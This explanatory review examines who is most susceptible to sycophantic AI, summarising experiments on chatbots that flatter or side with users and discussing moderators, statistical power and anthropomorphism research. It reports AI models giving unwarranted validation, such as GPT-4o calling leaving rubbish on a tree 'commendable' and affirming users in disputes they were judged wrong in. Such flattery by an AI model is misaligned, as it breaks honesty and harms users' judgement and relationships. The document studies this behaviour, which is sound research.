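# Who is most susceptible to sycophantic AI, and why susceptibility varies

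## What does it mean to be susceptible to sycophantic AI?

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate its user when this is not warranted. The term is mostly applied to chatbots built on large language models, which people now consult about their health, work and quarrels as well as about facts. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot, unlike a human sycophant, does not flatter in order to gain something. Its behaviour comes from its training. Developers adjust models towards replies that human raters approve of, and people tend to approve of agreement. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 89% agreed that this kind of training is the main cause.

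AI sycophancy became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after acknowledging that the model had become sycophantic. Since then, researchers have run experiments on how sycophantic replies affect people, and some have asked whether certain people are more susceptible than others. That question is hard to answer, partly because "susceptible" can mean several things.

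### Agreeing with a claim and siding with a person

In the simplest case of sycophancy, a user writes that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees. This kind is easy to test because the answer can be checked, and most research has concentrated on it. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models that openly defer to the user on a verifiable point, and only 12 with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work.

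*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "social sycophancy" for affirming the user as a person, including their actions, perspective and self-image. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you". Because the reply contradicts what the user wrote, a test that counted agreements would not classify it as sycophantic, even though it offers the comfort the user was probably hoping for.

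*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to keep up in company. It gives the example of a user who found no bins in a park, left bags of rubbish on a tree branch, and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o said it was not and called the intention to clean up "commendable". A human commenter said that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home.

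Researchers can't check a case like this in an atlas, so they need another standard for what is "not warranted". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that affirmation becomes sycophantic when it displaces independent judgement or a correction that the user needed. By this definition, a reply can be sycophantic without a factual error, and warmth, politeness or honest agreement alone is not sycophantic. Not everyone agrees on what counts as sycophancy. The experts in the survey readily called unwarranted praise sycophantic but were close to neutral about a deferential tone.

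The standard can also depend on who is asking. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compares a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve an easy sum. "Great job" suits the child but is excessive for the engineer. The paper's measure is the praise in a reply minus the praise the situation warrants. The better the user's contribution is relative to what one would expect from that user, the more praise is warranted. The researchers tested the measure on replies that people had labelled as excessive or not. Given one reply of each kind, the full measure ranked the pair correctly about 92% of the time, compared with about 86% for a version that ignored the user's expected ability. The same reply can therefore be sycophantic for one user and not for another, and an evaluation that assumes a generic user cannot detect this.

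### Four things that "most susceptible" can mean

Susceptibility, in the strict sense, is how much a given amount of sycophancy changes a person's beliefs, intentions or behaviour. Vulnerability is how much harm follows from that change. A person might also be called susceptible because of their exposure, which is the amount of sycophancy they receive, or their preference, which is whether they enjoy flattery and choose a chatbot that supplies it.

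Epidemiologists make similar distinctions. *Who is worthy of protection?* notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, preschool teachers had more contact with the virus than university lecturers did, while age and existing illness affected how severe an infection became. The terms for these distinctions are less settled. *Particulate Matter–Induced Health Effects*, a review of air pollution research, found that some reports use "susceptible" only for biological factors, others include income and housing, and definitions of "vulnerable" also vary. Writing on AI is similarly inconsistent, so a headline about "vulnerable users" may refer to any of the four.

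Imagine two users, Dana and Marcus. Most evenings, Dana talks to a chatbot about whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and it keeps telling her that she knows her own body best. She likes this and wouldn't switch to a blunter model. But she discounts most of what it says, and an affirming reply raises her confidence that stopping is right only from 4.0 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Marcus uses a chatbot about once a month, and praise irritates him. Yet a single affirming reply about a quarrel with his neighbour over a hedge raises his confidence that he is in the right from 4.0 to 5.5 on the same scale.

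Marcus is by far the more susceptible. Dana has greater exposure and a stronger preference, and she is more vulnerable, because even a small shift could lead her to a decision that damages her health. Marcus risks only a year of bad relations with his neighbour. A doctor worried about harm would therefore look for people like Dana, even though an experiment that measured change after one reply would find more of it in Marcus.

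Dana's small shifts might add up over the months, but showing that requires separate evidence. In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants' certainty in their own views stayed flat or declined slightly from session to session, even as they increasingly felt that the sycophantic AI understood them.

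Preference is probably the easiest of the four to mistake for susceptibility, because researchers can measure it by asking people what they like. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time. People evidently differ in taste, but we cannot tell from this result whether those who chose the sycophantic AI were also the most influenced by it.

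Some evidence suggests that people can like a sycophantic reply less without being less influenced by it. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower in quality, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far sycophancy shifted the two groups' judgements. Warning labels seem to have a similar effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of warning with no warning and found that the warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

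Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but how often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. This is only weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't affect opinions, because each version had only about 50 users and an AI that agrees with someone gives that person no reason to switch sides. Agreement is more likely to affect confidence, and people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less sure of their opinions than people who talked to the unmodified model.

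People can differ in how much sycophancy they encounter as well as in how strongly they respond to it. In the differential susceptibility to media effects model, used in research on news and entertainment, personal differences help explain both what people consume and how it affects them. *News Media Use and Crime Perceptions* applies this model to crime news. Suppose that lonely people hold unusually inflated views of themselves after a year with a chatbot. They may have responded more strongly to each flattering reply, or they may just have received more of them. Researchers will struggle to distinguish these explanations using usage records alone. An experiment can distinguish them because the researcher controls how much sycophancy each participant receives.

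### Moderators

Susceptibility has an awkward property, which is that nobody can observe it directly in a single person. It is the difference between what someone believes after a sycophantic reply and what the same person would have believed after a different reply, and each person gets only one of the two. (The figures for Dana and Marcus exist only because they are invented.) Researchers therefore assign people to the two kinds of reply at random and compare groups. To find out whether a trait matters, they fit an equation:

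outcome = b0 + b1(sycophancy) + b2(trait) + b3(sycophancy × trait)

Take the outcome to be how far people feel they are in the right, from 1 to 7. Sycophancy is 1 for people who received a sycophantic reply and 0 for everyone else. The trait is a score in standard deviations from the average, so that 0 is an average person and +1 is someone higher than roughly five people in six. Then b0 is the rating of an average person who received the other reply, b1 is the effect of sycophancy on an average person, and b2 is the difference that the trait makes when there is no sycophancy. The last term, b3, is how much the effect of sycophancy grows or shrinks with each standard deviation of the trait. Collecting the terms that contain sycophancy gives its effect on any given person:

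effect of sycophancy = b1 + b3(trait)

A moderator is a trait or circumstance for which b3 is not zero. If b1 is 1.0 and b3 is 0.3, sycophancy moves a person one standard deviation above the trait's mean by 1.3 points and a person one standard deviation below it by 0.7. If another trait has a b2 of 0.5 and a b3 of 0, people who score high on it feel more in the right whatever the AI tells them, but sycophancy still moves everyone by 1.0 point. The table compares the two traits, with b0 at 3.0 for both and b2 at 0 for the moderator.

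| Trait score | Moderator: other reply | Moderator: sycophantic reply | Non-moderator: other reply | Non-moderator: sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SD below the mean | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| At the mean | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| One SD above the mean | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Looking only at people who received sycophantic replies makes the wrong trait appear to matter more. High and low scorers on the trait that does not moderate anything differ by a full point (4.5 against 3.5), while high and low scorers on the real moderator differ by only 0.6. A survey of people who already use a flattering chatbot would lead to this error because it has no comparison group.

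The expert survey by Ye and colleagues contains a real interaction of this kind. Experts rated behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Behaviours directed at the user as a person averaged 0.14 when implicit and 1.15 when explicit. Behaviours directed at the user's opinions averaged 1.20 when implicit and 1.13 when explicit. Explicitness raised the average rating by about a point for behaviours directed at the person but made almost no difference for those directed at opinions, so the target of the behaviour moderated the effect of explicitness.

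The size of b1 also depends on what the "other reply" was. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the non-sycophantic AI disapproved of what the user had done, so their estimates combine the effects of affirmation and criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues mainly used a neutral AI that set out several perspectives. A person might look very susceptible in the first design because they react strongly to criticism, even if flattery has little effect on them.

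Nearly everybody can be susceptible even if b3 is above zero. With the invented numbers, even someone two standard deviations below the mean moves by 0.4 points. Cheng and colleagues concluded that "almost anyone can be susceptible", and that could be true even if some people move three times as far as others. Detecting such differences requires large samples. In an experiment that splits people evenly between the two replies, the statistical uncertainty is about as large for b3 as for b1. If b3 is three-tenths the size of b1, detecting it equally clearly therefore requires roughly eleven times as many participants.

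### Measuring a trait

Psychologists usually measure a trait with a questionnaire. Its items are typically statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the score is the sum or average of the ratings. For some items, agreeing indicates less of the trait. Researchers reverse the ratings on these items before calculating the score, so that a person who agrees with everything does not automatically score high.

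Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) show how such a scale is developed in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, although theirs rates a chatbot rather than a person. They tested 30 items on several hundred people and kept eight. One is "Showed excessive flattery". Another, "Disagreed with A's points", where A is the user, is scored in reverse. The eight items fall into three clusters: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

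Reliability is the consistency of a score, such as whether the items agree with one another or whether a person gets a similar result a month later. Averaging several answers improves reliability because random errors tend to cancel. In the expert survey, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.18, where 1 is perfect, and the average over all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.96. An unreliable trait score makes a moderator look weaker than it is. If only 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, a true b3 of 0.3 will appear to be about 0.25.

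A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. To check this, Rehani and colleagues compared chatbots instructed to be highly sycophantic with chatbots instructed not to be, and the sycophantic ones scored higher. This leaves open whether excitement is really part of sycophancy, and showing that the score is reliable wouldn't settle that. Trait measures can have the same problem. A loneliness questionnaire that counted friends could give consistent results and still fail to measure loneliness, which is the felt lack of wanted connection, because people with many friends can be lonely.

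### The three traits

Three traits are repeatedly proposed as moderators of susceptibility, and psychologists have linked all three to mind attribution, the judgement that something has thoughts, intentions, feelings or consciousness. The hypothesis is that these traits affect how readily people see a mind in an AI, and that people give more weight to praise from something with a mind than to praise from a tool. Even if a trait predicts who sees a mind in a machine, it may not predict who gives way to its flattery.

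Dispositional anthropomorphism is the most direct candidate. It is a person's stable tendency to attribute human qualities, especially a mind, to nonhuman things. The usual measure is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which asks about things like robots, animals and mountains.

The argument that loneliness makes people more susceptible rests on a proposal by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues that people who lack company are motivated to see a humanlike mind in something nonhuman. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) presents this argument and reasons to doubt it. Chronic loneliness can make people distrustful and less inclined to engage with others, and in one study, anxiety about close relationships predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

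Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, not their ability to do it. People who score high on it might question a first impression that the chatbot has a mind. They might also examine a flattering reply before accepting it, whether or not they think the chatbot has a mind. This argument therefore predicts a negative b3, unlike the arguments about anthropomorphism and loneliness, which predict a positive one.

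## Do experiments find that sycophantic AI affects some people more than others?

Experiments show fairly clearly that sycophantic AI changes people's judgement on average. They have found much less evidence that it affects some people more than others, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. The experiments only partly support that conclusion, because they were too small to reliably detect any but big differences between people. The researchers also mostly looked at traits other than anthropomorphism, loneliness and need for cognition.

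### Average effects

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments, with the planned analyses recorded in advance. In the first (study 2a), 804 people each imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Forum users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

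Study 2b used the same disputes with 801 people. In study 3, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in each experiment, in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

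| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined dispute (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| 2b: imagined dispute (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| 3: live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Sycophancy's effect on how right people felt was about half as large in the live chat as in study 2a, perhaps because people hold firmer views about a conflict they have lived through than about one they have just read. The disputes also differed, because the researchers chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts for the live chat. Even so, the effect in the live chat was a full point on a seven-point scale, which is a lot for one conversation. After the sycophantic reply, participants were also less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote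 to the other person in the dispute (50%, compared with 75% after the critical reply).

Political opinions show a similar pattern. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk briefly with chatbots, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people's beliefs had the opposite effect. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

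Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the last of these experiments compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If that holds more widely, the people who most enjoy flattery may not be the people whose opinions it changes, and a trait could predict one response without predicting the other.

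Ibrahim and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects people's relationships, and mostly found smaller effects. They reported effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small. In their study 2, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic AI as giving more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and more validation and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.73). These differences are well above 0.2, but they describe how people saw the AI, not how it changed them. In study 3, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18), and were more likely to feel that they had already talked the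 matter through enough (*d* = 0.26).

Study 4 followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations each, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people who used the neutral AI, users of the sycophantic AI came closer to treating it as equal to friends and family for advice (*d* = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people, and the researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility.

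Sycophancy does not affect every outcome researchers have measured. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people each wrote two emails, including a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from an AI. People who used the accuracy-first version of the AI added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for people who used a mildly sycophantic version, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

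### Tests of individual traits

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of sycophancy varied with participants' age, gender, race, attitudes towards AI, experience with AI and "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). For each trait, they estimated an interaction with sycophancy, which is b3 in the previous section's equation.

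In study 2a, one trait, attitudes towards AI, clearly moderated the effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right. Each extra point on the attitude scale increased the effect by 0.30 points (q = 0.002, where q is a p-value adjusted for the number of tests). The effect would therefore differ by 1.2 points between two people four points apart on the scale, more than half the average effect. The same test was not significant in the live chat. No demographic or personality trait moderated either outcome after the adjustment.

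Some traits predicted people's answers without changing the effect of sycophancy. In both study 2a and the live chat, more agreeable people were more willing to repair the relationship, whichever reply they received. This difference corresponds to b2 in the equation, so it is not a difference in susceptibility.

In their preprint, which covers studies 2a and 3, Cheng and colleagues list all 12 interactions that reached p < 0.05 before adjustment. The adjusted values imply that the researchers ran 21 or 22 tests for each of six outcomes in each study, or about 260 in all. If no trait moderated anything, chance alone would produce about 13 results below 0.05, so most of the 12 are probably noise. The largest coefficient, for non-binary participants' willingness to repair, rests on only ten people.

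The evidence that attitudes towards AI matter is harder to dismiss. With each extra point on the attitude scale, sycophantic AI reduced willingness to repair by a further 0.21 points in study 2a and 0.20 points in the live chat. Neither result was significant after adjustment for multiple testing, although the first missed the threshold only narrowly (q = 0.0505). But the two estimates came from separate samples and were almost the same. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.055, nearly four standard errors from zero. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the trait was chosen after seeing which results looked promising. Still, a real difference seems more likely than a coincidence.

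The cause of the difference is less clear, because the researchers asked about attitudes towards AI at the end of each experiment. People who found the AI's reply convincing may have formed a better opinion of AI in general. Their attitude would then be partly a result of being influenced, rather than a trait that made them easier to influence. Asking these questions before the conversation would largely solve this problem.

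Ibrahim and colleagues chose in advance which factors to test as moderators of sycophantic AI's effects, and did not detect any that mattered. In the three-week trial, the effects did not differ significantly with the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their prior trust in AI advice. In study 3, the effects did not differ significantly with how close people were to the person they would normally confide in. In study 2, people's ratings did not vary with the type of relationship they had with that person or with how often they used AI.

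The main text gives no estimates for these results, so a reader cannot tell whether the differences were close to zero or merely uncertain. The researchers report moderator tests only for the trial's four primary outcomes, and sycophancy had a clear average effect on only one of these, the inclination to seek advice from AI. Social satisfaction, which dropped, was an exploratory outcome, so it is still unknown whether the drop was larger for some people than for others.

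The other two teams provide little evidence about who is more affected. Naveed and Fain recorded how often people used chatbots and how familiar they were with each topic, but did not test whether either changed the effect of sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues report only average effects in their abstract, but their samples included similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so they could at least compare the two groups.

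### Affirmation or criticism

Cheng and colleagues used a disapproving AI for comparison, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues mainly used a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with this by having a model write a reply and then removing any validating language in a second step.

Some results suggest that the disapproving AI accounts for part of the one-point effect that Cheng and colleagues found in the live chat. In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than people who used a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people on conflicts like those in the studies by Cheng and colleagues. After one conversation, users of the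 sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral AI did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These findings do not contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, because blame and perspective-taking are not the same as feeling in the right.

Affirmation can have an effect of its own, at least on political opinions. In the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, a control group talked about cats and dogs with a chatbot that neither affirmed nor challenged their politics. Naveed and Fain instead used an ordinary model with no special instructions as the comparison. That model was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 72% of the time on one standard test, so making it more sycophantic may not have changed much.

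The choice of comparison also matters for moderators, such as attitudes towards AI. In study 2a, people who liked AI more moved further in the direction of the reply they received. Each extra point on the attitude scale went with feeling about 0.18 points more in the right after a sycophantic reply, and about 0.12 points less in the right after a critical one. These figures are rough estimates, because the preprint reports how attitudes related to each outcome across both groups combined. Since the groups were about the same size, adding or subtracting half the interaction gives an approximate figure for each.

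In the live chat, each extra point was associated with about 0.26 points more willingness to repair after criticism, but only about 0.06 points more after sycophancy. Most of the difference in that experiment therefore came from how people responded to criticism. This suggests that AI enthusiasts are more open to its advice in general, rather than especially susceptible to flattery. If so, an AI that told them they were wrong would also influence them more than it would influence other people. An experiment comparing sycophantic, neutral and critical AIs could test this properly.

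### What a null result can exclude

An experiment that finds no significant moderator may still have missed a fairly large one. Readers can use the published confidence intervals to estimate how large an effect it could have missed.

In the live chat by Cheng and colleagues, the 95% interval for feeling in the right runs from 0.81 to 1.26. That width is about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.115. The standard error of b3 is about the same if the trait is measured in standard deviations and the two groups are equal in size. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 if the true b3 were about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 0.32. The same calculation for willingness to repair gives 0.38.

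The table shows what differences of this size would mean. The last row applies the same reasoning to the three-week trial, assuming each of its four groups had about 340 people.

| Outcome | Average effect | Smallest b3 with an 80% chance of detection | Effect one SD below the trait's mean | Effect one SD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling more in the right, live chat (points) | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.35 |
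| Less willing to repair, live chat (points) | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Shift towards seeking advice from AI, three weeks (SDs) | 0.19 | 0.21 | about 0 | 0.40 |

The live-chat experiment had a good chance of detecting a trait's influence if sycophancy's effect on feeling in the right was nearly twice as large in high scorers as in low scorers. For willingness to repair, the effect would have to be about eight times as large in high scorers, and the experiment would have missed a threefold difference more often than not. The three-week trial could reliably detect a moderator only if sycophancy had almost no effect on people who scored one standard deviation below the mean on it.

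These figures assume a single test, but Cheng and colleagues ran about 21 for each outcome in the live chat and adjusted for them. If only one of those traits mattered, its p-value would have to be about 0.0024 or lower to remain significant. That raises the thresholds to about 0.45 for feeling in the right and 0.52 for willingness to repair. The second number is larger than the average effect, so the experiment could reliably detect a moderator of willingness to repair only if low scorers became slightly more willing to apologise after an AI had told them they were right. The adjustment is sensible because it helps keep researchers from reporting chance results as real effects, but a trait that just missed the threshold could still matter.

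Unreliable measures make detection even harder. The personality questionnaire had two items for each of the five traits. If only half of the variation in a two-item score reflected real differences between people, the observed b3 would be about 30% smaller than the true one. The true b3 would then have to be about 0.45, rather than 0.32, to have the same chance of detection in a single test. People usually know their own age, so finding no difference by age is more informative than finding no difference by agreeableness.

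### Can almost anyone be susceptible?

Cheng and colleagues based this conclusion partly on the effects persisting when they controlled for people's traits. That is weak evidence about differences between people, and the interaction tests are the relevant evidence. Random assignment already makes the two groups similar in age, personality and everything else, so controlling for these traits should hardly change the average effect, even if sycophancy affected only half the population.

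An average can also hide large differences between people. The one-point effect in the live chat could mean that everyone moved by one point, or equally that half the participants moved by two points and the other half did not move. An interaction test can distinguish these possibilities only if the researchers measured a trait that separates the two halves.

The interaction tests do support a limited version of the conclusion. For someone two standard deviations below the mean on a trait to be unaffected, b3 would have to be about half the average effect, or roughly 0.5 points for feeling in the right. If the scale measured the trait accurately, the live chat had a better than 90% chance of detecting a moderator that large, even after adjustment. None appeared, so low scorers on the traits that the researchers measured well are probably not immune.

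The same reasoning doesn't hold for willingness to repair. The required b3 is only about 0.25, and the live chat experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting it in a single test and about a 10% chance after adjustment. So if people with certain traits were just as willing to apologise after talking to a sycophantic AI as after talking to a critical one, the experiment would probably have missed it.

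Researchers can study how susceptibility varies without first guessing which trait is responsible. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant completes ten tasks in random order: at least three without AI, at least three after talking to an ordinary chatbot and at least three after talking to a more sycophantic one. This lets researchers compare the same person's results across the three conditions. Three or four tasks per condition are too few to measure the effect reliably for any one person. With enough participants, though, researchers can estimate how much the effect varies from person to person, and so whether there is a substantial difference for any trait to explain.

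### Missing traits and missing people

Cheng and colleagues did not list the IDAQ, a loneliness scale or a need for cognition scale among their measures in studies 2a and 3, and Naveed and Fain's questionnaires did not include them either. The moderators that Ibrahim and colleagues report do not include any of these three traits. The closest one is the strength of people's social networks, but people with many friends can be lonely, so that result cannot show whether loneliness matters.

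LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at MIT that looks more directly at who is affected. The researchers record how confident people are at the start and how well they recognise that the AI is being sycophantic. They separately vary whether the AI shifts its factual answer towards the user's belief and whether its tone is flattering. They think sycophancy might help some people, such as new employees who lack confidence, but may not help people who already rely on AI too much.

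The samples also leave out children, most people who do not speak English, and anyone too unwell to complete a survey. All four teams recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays adults to take part in research. Half of the participants in Naveed and Fain's opinion study used chatbots every day, and only 4% never did. Ibrahim and colleagues matched their three-week sample to the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, but this does not make it representative in loneliness or mental health. If very lonely people rarely join sites like Prolific, an experiment could find no link between loneliness and susceptibility because too few of its participants were lonely enough.

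In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues narrowed the sample further. They recruited 1,713 people and excluded 881 who had not experienced a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. They chose mild conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so nobody in the experiment talked to a sycophantic AI about a delusion or a plan to harm themselves. Cheng and colleagues can therefore say that sycophancy affects people outside groups already known to be vulnerable, but not whether it affects those groups more.

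## Why do some people attribute a mind to machines more readily than others?

The main experiments on sycophantic AI did not test whether people who readily see a mind in a machine are easier to influence. The reasons to expect this come from older research on anthropomorphism, mostly about pets, gods, gadgets and robots. Psychologists developed a theory of why people differ in this tendency and a questionnaire, the IDAQ, to measure it. Small experiments support part of the theory. The IDAQ gives fairly consistent scores, but it predicts people's responses to robots only weakly, and in one experiment it hardly predicted their responses to language models.

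### The three-factor theory

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo argued that anthropomorphism depends mainly on what knowledge comes to mind, how much a person wants to understand and predict the thing in front of them, and how much they want company.

The researchers call the first factor "elicited agent knowledge". People know more about being human than about being anything else, and this knowledge comes to mind quickly. When they meet something unfamiliar, they tend to start from what a person would think or want, and may then correct that guess using other knowledge. Young children, who know a lot about people and little about biology, attribute human qualities to animals very freely and do so less as they learn more. A human appearance also brings knowledge about humans to mind. Most chatbots have no face, but they write fluently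 in the first person, which until recently only humans did.

At the correction stage, people who score high on need for cognition should be more likely to go beyond their first guess and so anthropomorphise less.

Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Attributing beliefs and desires to something can help satisfy this wish by supplying a reason for its puzzling behaviour. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) recounts a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving shapes, and all but one described it as a human drama. People with a stronger desire for control would be expected to anthropomorphise more.

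The third factor, "sociality motivation", is the wish for connection with others, and it leads to the prediction that lonely people anthropomorphise more. Several studies have found this pattern, but the evidence has problems.

The prediction about need for cognition is less straightforward than the other two because people who enjoy thinking may also be especially keen to work out why a chatbot behaves as it does. Effectance would then make them more likely to see a mind in it. The outcome probably depends on whether they have another explanation. A programmer who gets a strange reply can attribute it to the training data, while someone who knows nothing about training data may conclude that the chatbot is in a mood.

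All three factors also vary within one person. Someone may see more of a mind in a chatbot after a lonely week, or after it has given two different answers to the same question. Stable traits can therefore explain only part of why people respond differently to the same machine.

### Experiments on effectance

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports the most direct tests of effectance. In one experiment, 63 people watched six short videos of a robot called R1, which put dishes away and tried to turn on a broken vacuum cleaner. In one video, a person hit R1. Each video stopped before the end and showed two possible outcomes, such as R1 hitting back or retreating. The researchers asked some participants, chosen at random, to predict what R1 would do and promised them a dollar for each correct answer. The others only read the two outcomes.

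Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much R1 had a mind of its own, intentions, desires, consciousness and emotions. The average rating was 2.20 among people who had a reason to predict the robot's behaviour and 1.65 among the others (*d* = 0.56). Both groups had seen the same robot do the same things, so the difference came from the viewers' goals.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that motivation matters. The paid participants also rated R1 somewhat higher on qualities unrelated to having a mind, such as efficiency, and that increase did not differ significantly from the increase in their ratings of its mind. Perhaps people who attend closely to a robot become more impressed by it in general.

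Another of their experiments suggests that people don't need to like a gadget to see a mind in it, which makes that explanation less likely. The researchers gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that can run away from its owner. In one version, the owner could program Clocky to run away or to jump on them. In the other, Clocky did one or the other unpredictably. People attributed more of a mind to gadgets described as unpredictable (2.02 compared with 1.69, again on a scale from 1 to 7), but found them less attractive and less efficient.

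In a third experiment, 55 museum visitors put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. Its answers were random, but either five, eight or two in ten were "yes", depending on the visitor. On a scale from 1 to 5, mind ratings averaged 1.87 for evenly split answers, 1.57 for mostly "yes" and 1.26 for mostly "no". Only the difference between evenly split and mostly "no" was significant by itself. A chatbot that always agrees is also predictable in one respect, so effectance is no reason to expect that agreement alone would make it seem more like a person.

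Treating something as humanlike can also make people feel that they understand it. Waytz and colleagues asked 42 people to write about four things, including a puppy and a robot, describing two in human terms and two objectively. People felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had described in human terms. The researchers did not check whether people's predictions were better, so this feeling could have been an illusion.

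The average ratings in these experiments were all low, and the researchers mostly moved people from seeing almost no mind in a machine to seeing slightly more. A rating of 2.20 on a scale where 1 means "not at all" hardly shows that people believed the robot was conscious. In a brain-scanning experiment with similar gadgets, four of the 23 participants gave every gadget the lowest possible rating.

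These experiments also changed people's circumstances rather than measuring their traits. The evidence on desire for control comes from an earlier study in which people watched videos of two dogs, one less predictable than the other. People with a strong desire for control attributed more human qualities to both dogs. This result fits the theory, but it is a correlation and concerns dogs rather than machines.

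### The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire

*Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) introduced the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) to measure people's general tendency to anthropomorphise. It has 15 scored items, such as "To what extent does the average fish have free will?", which people answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue for researchers who study how people interact with robots, lists all 15 in its IDAQ entry.

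The items cover five qualities: free will, intentions, consciousness, emotions and "a mind of its own". Each quality has one item about technology, one about animals and one about the rest of nature. The table shows the ratings of an invented respondent, Helen.

| Quality | Technology | Animals | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Car: 0 | Fish: 5 | Mountain: 0 |
| Intentions | Technology in general: 1 | Cows: 6 | Wind: 0 |
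| Consciousness | Robot: 1 | Reptile: 7 | Ocean: 0 |
| Emotions | Television set: 0 | Cheetah: 8 | The environment: 1 |
| A mind of its own | Computer: 3 | Insect: 4 | Tree: 2 |
| Total | 5 | 30 | 3 |

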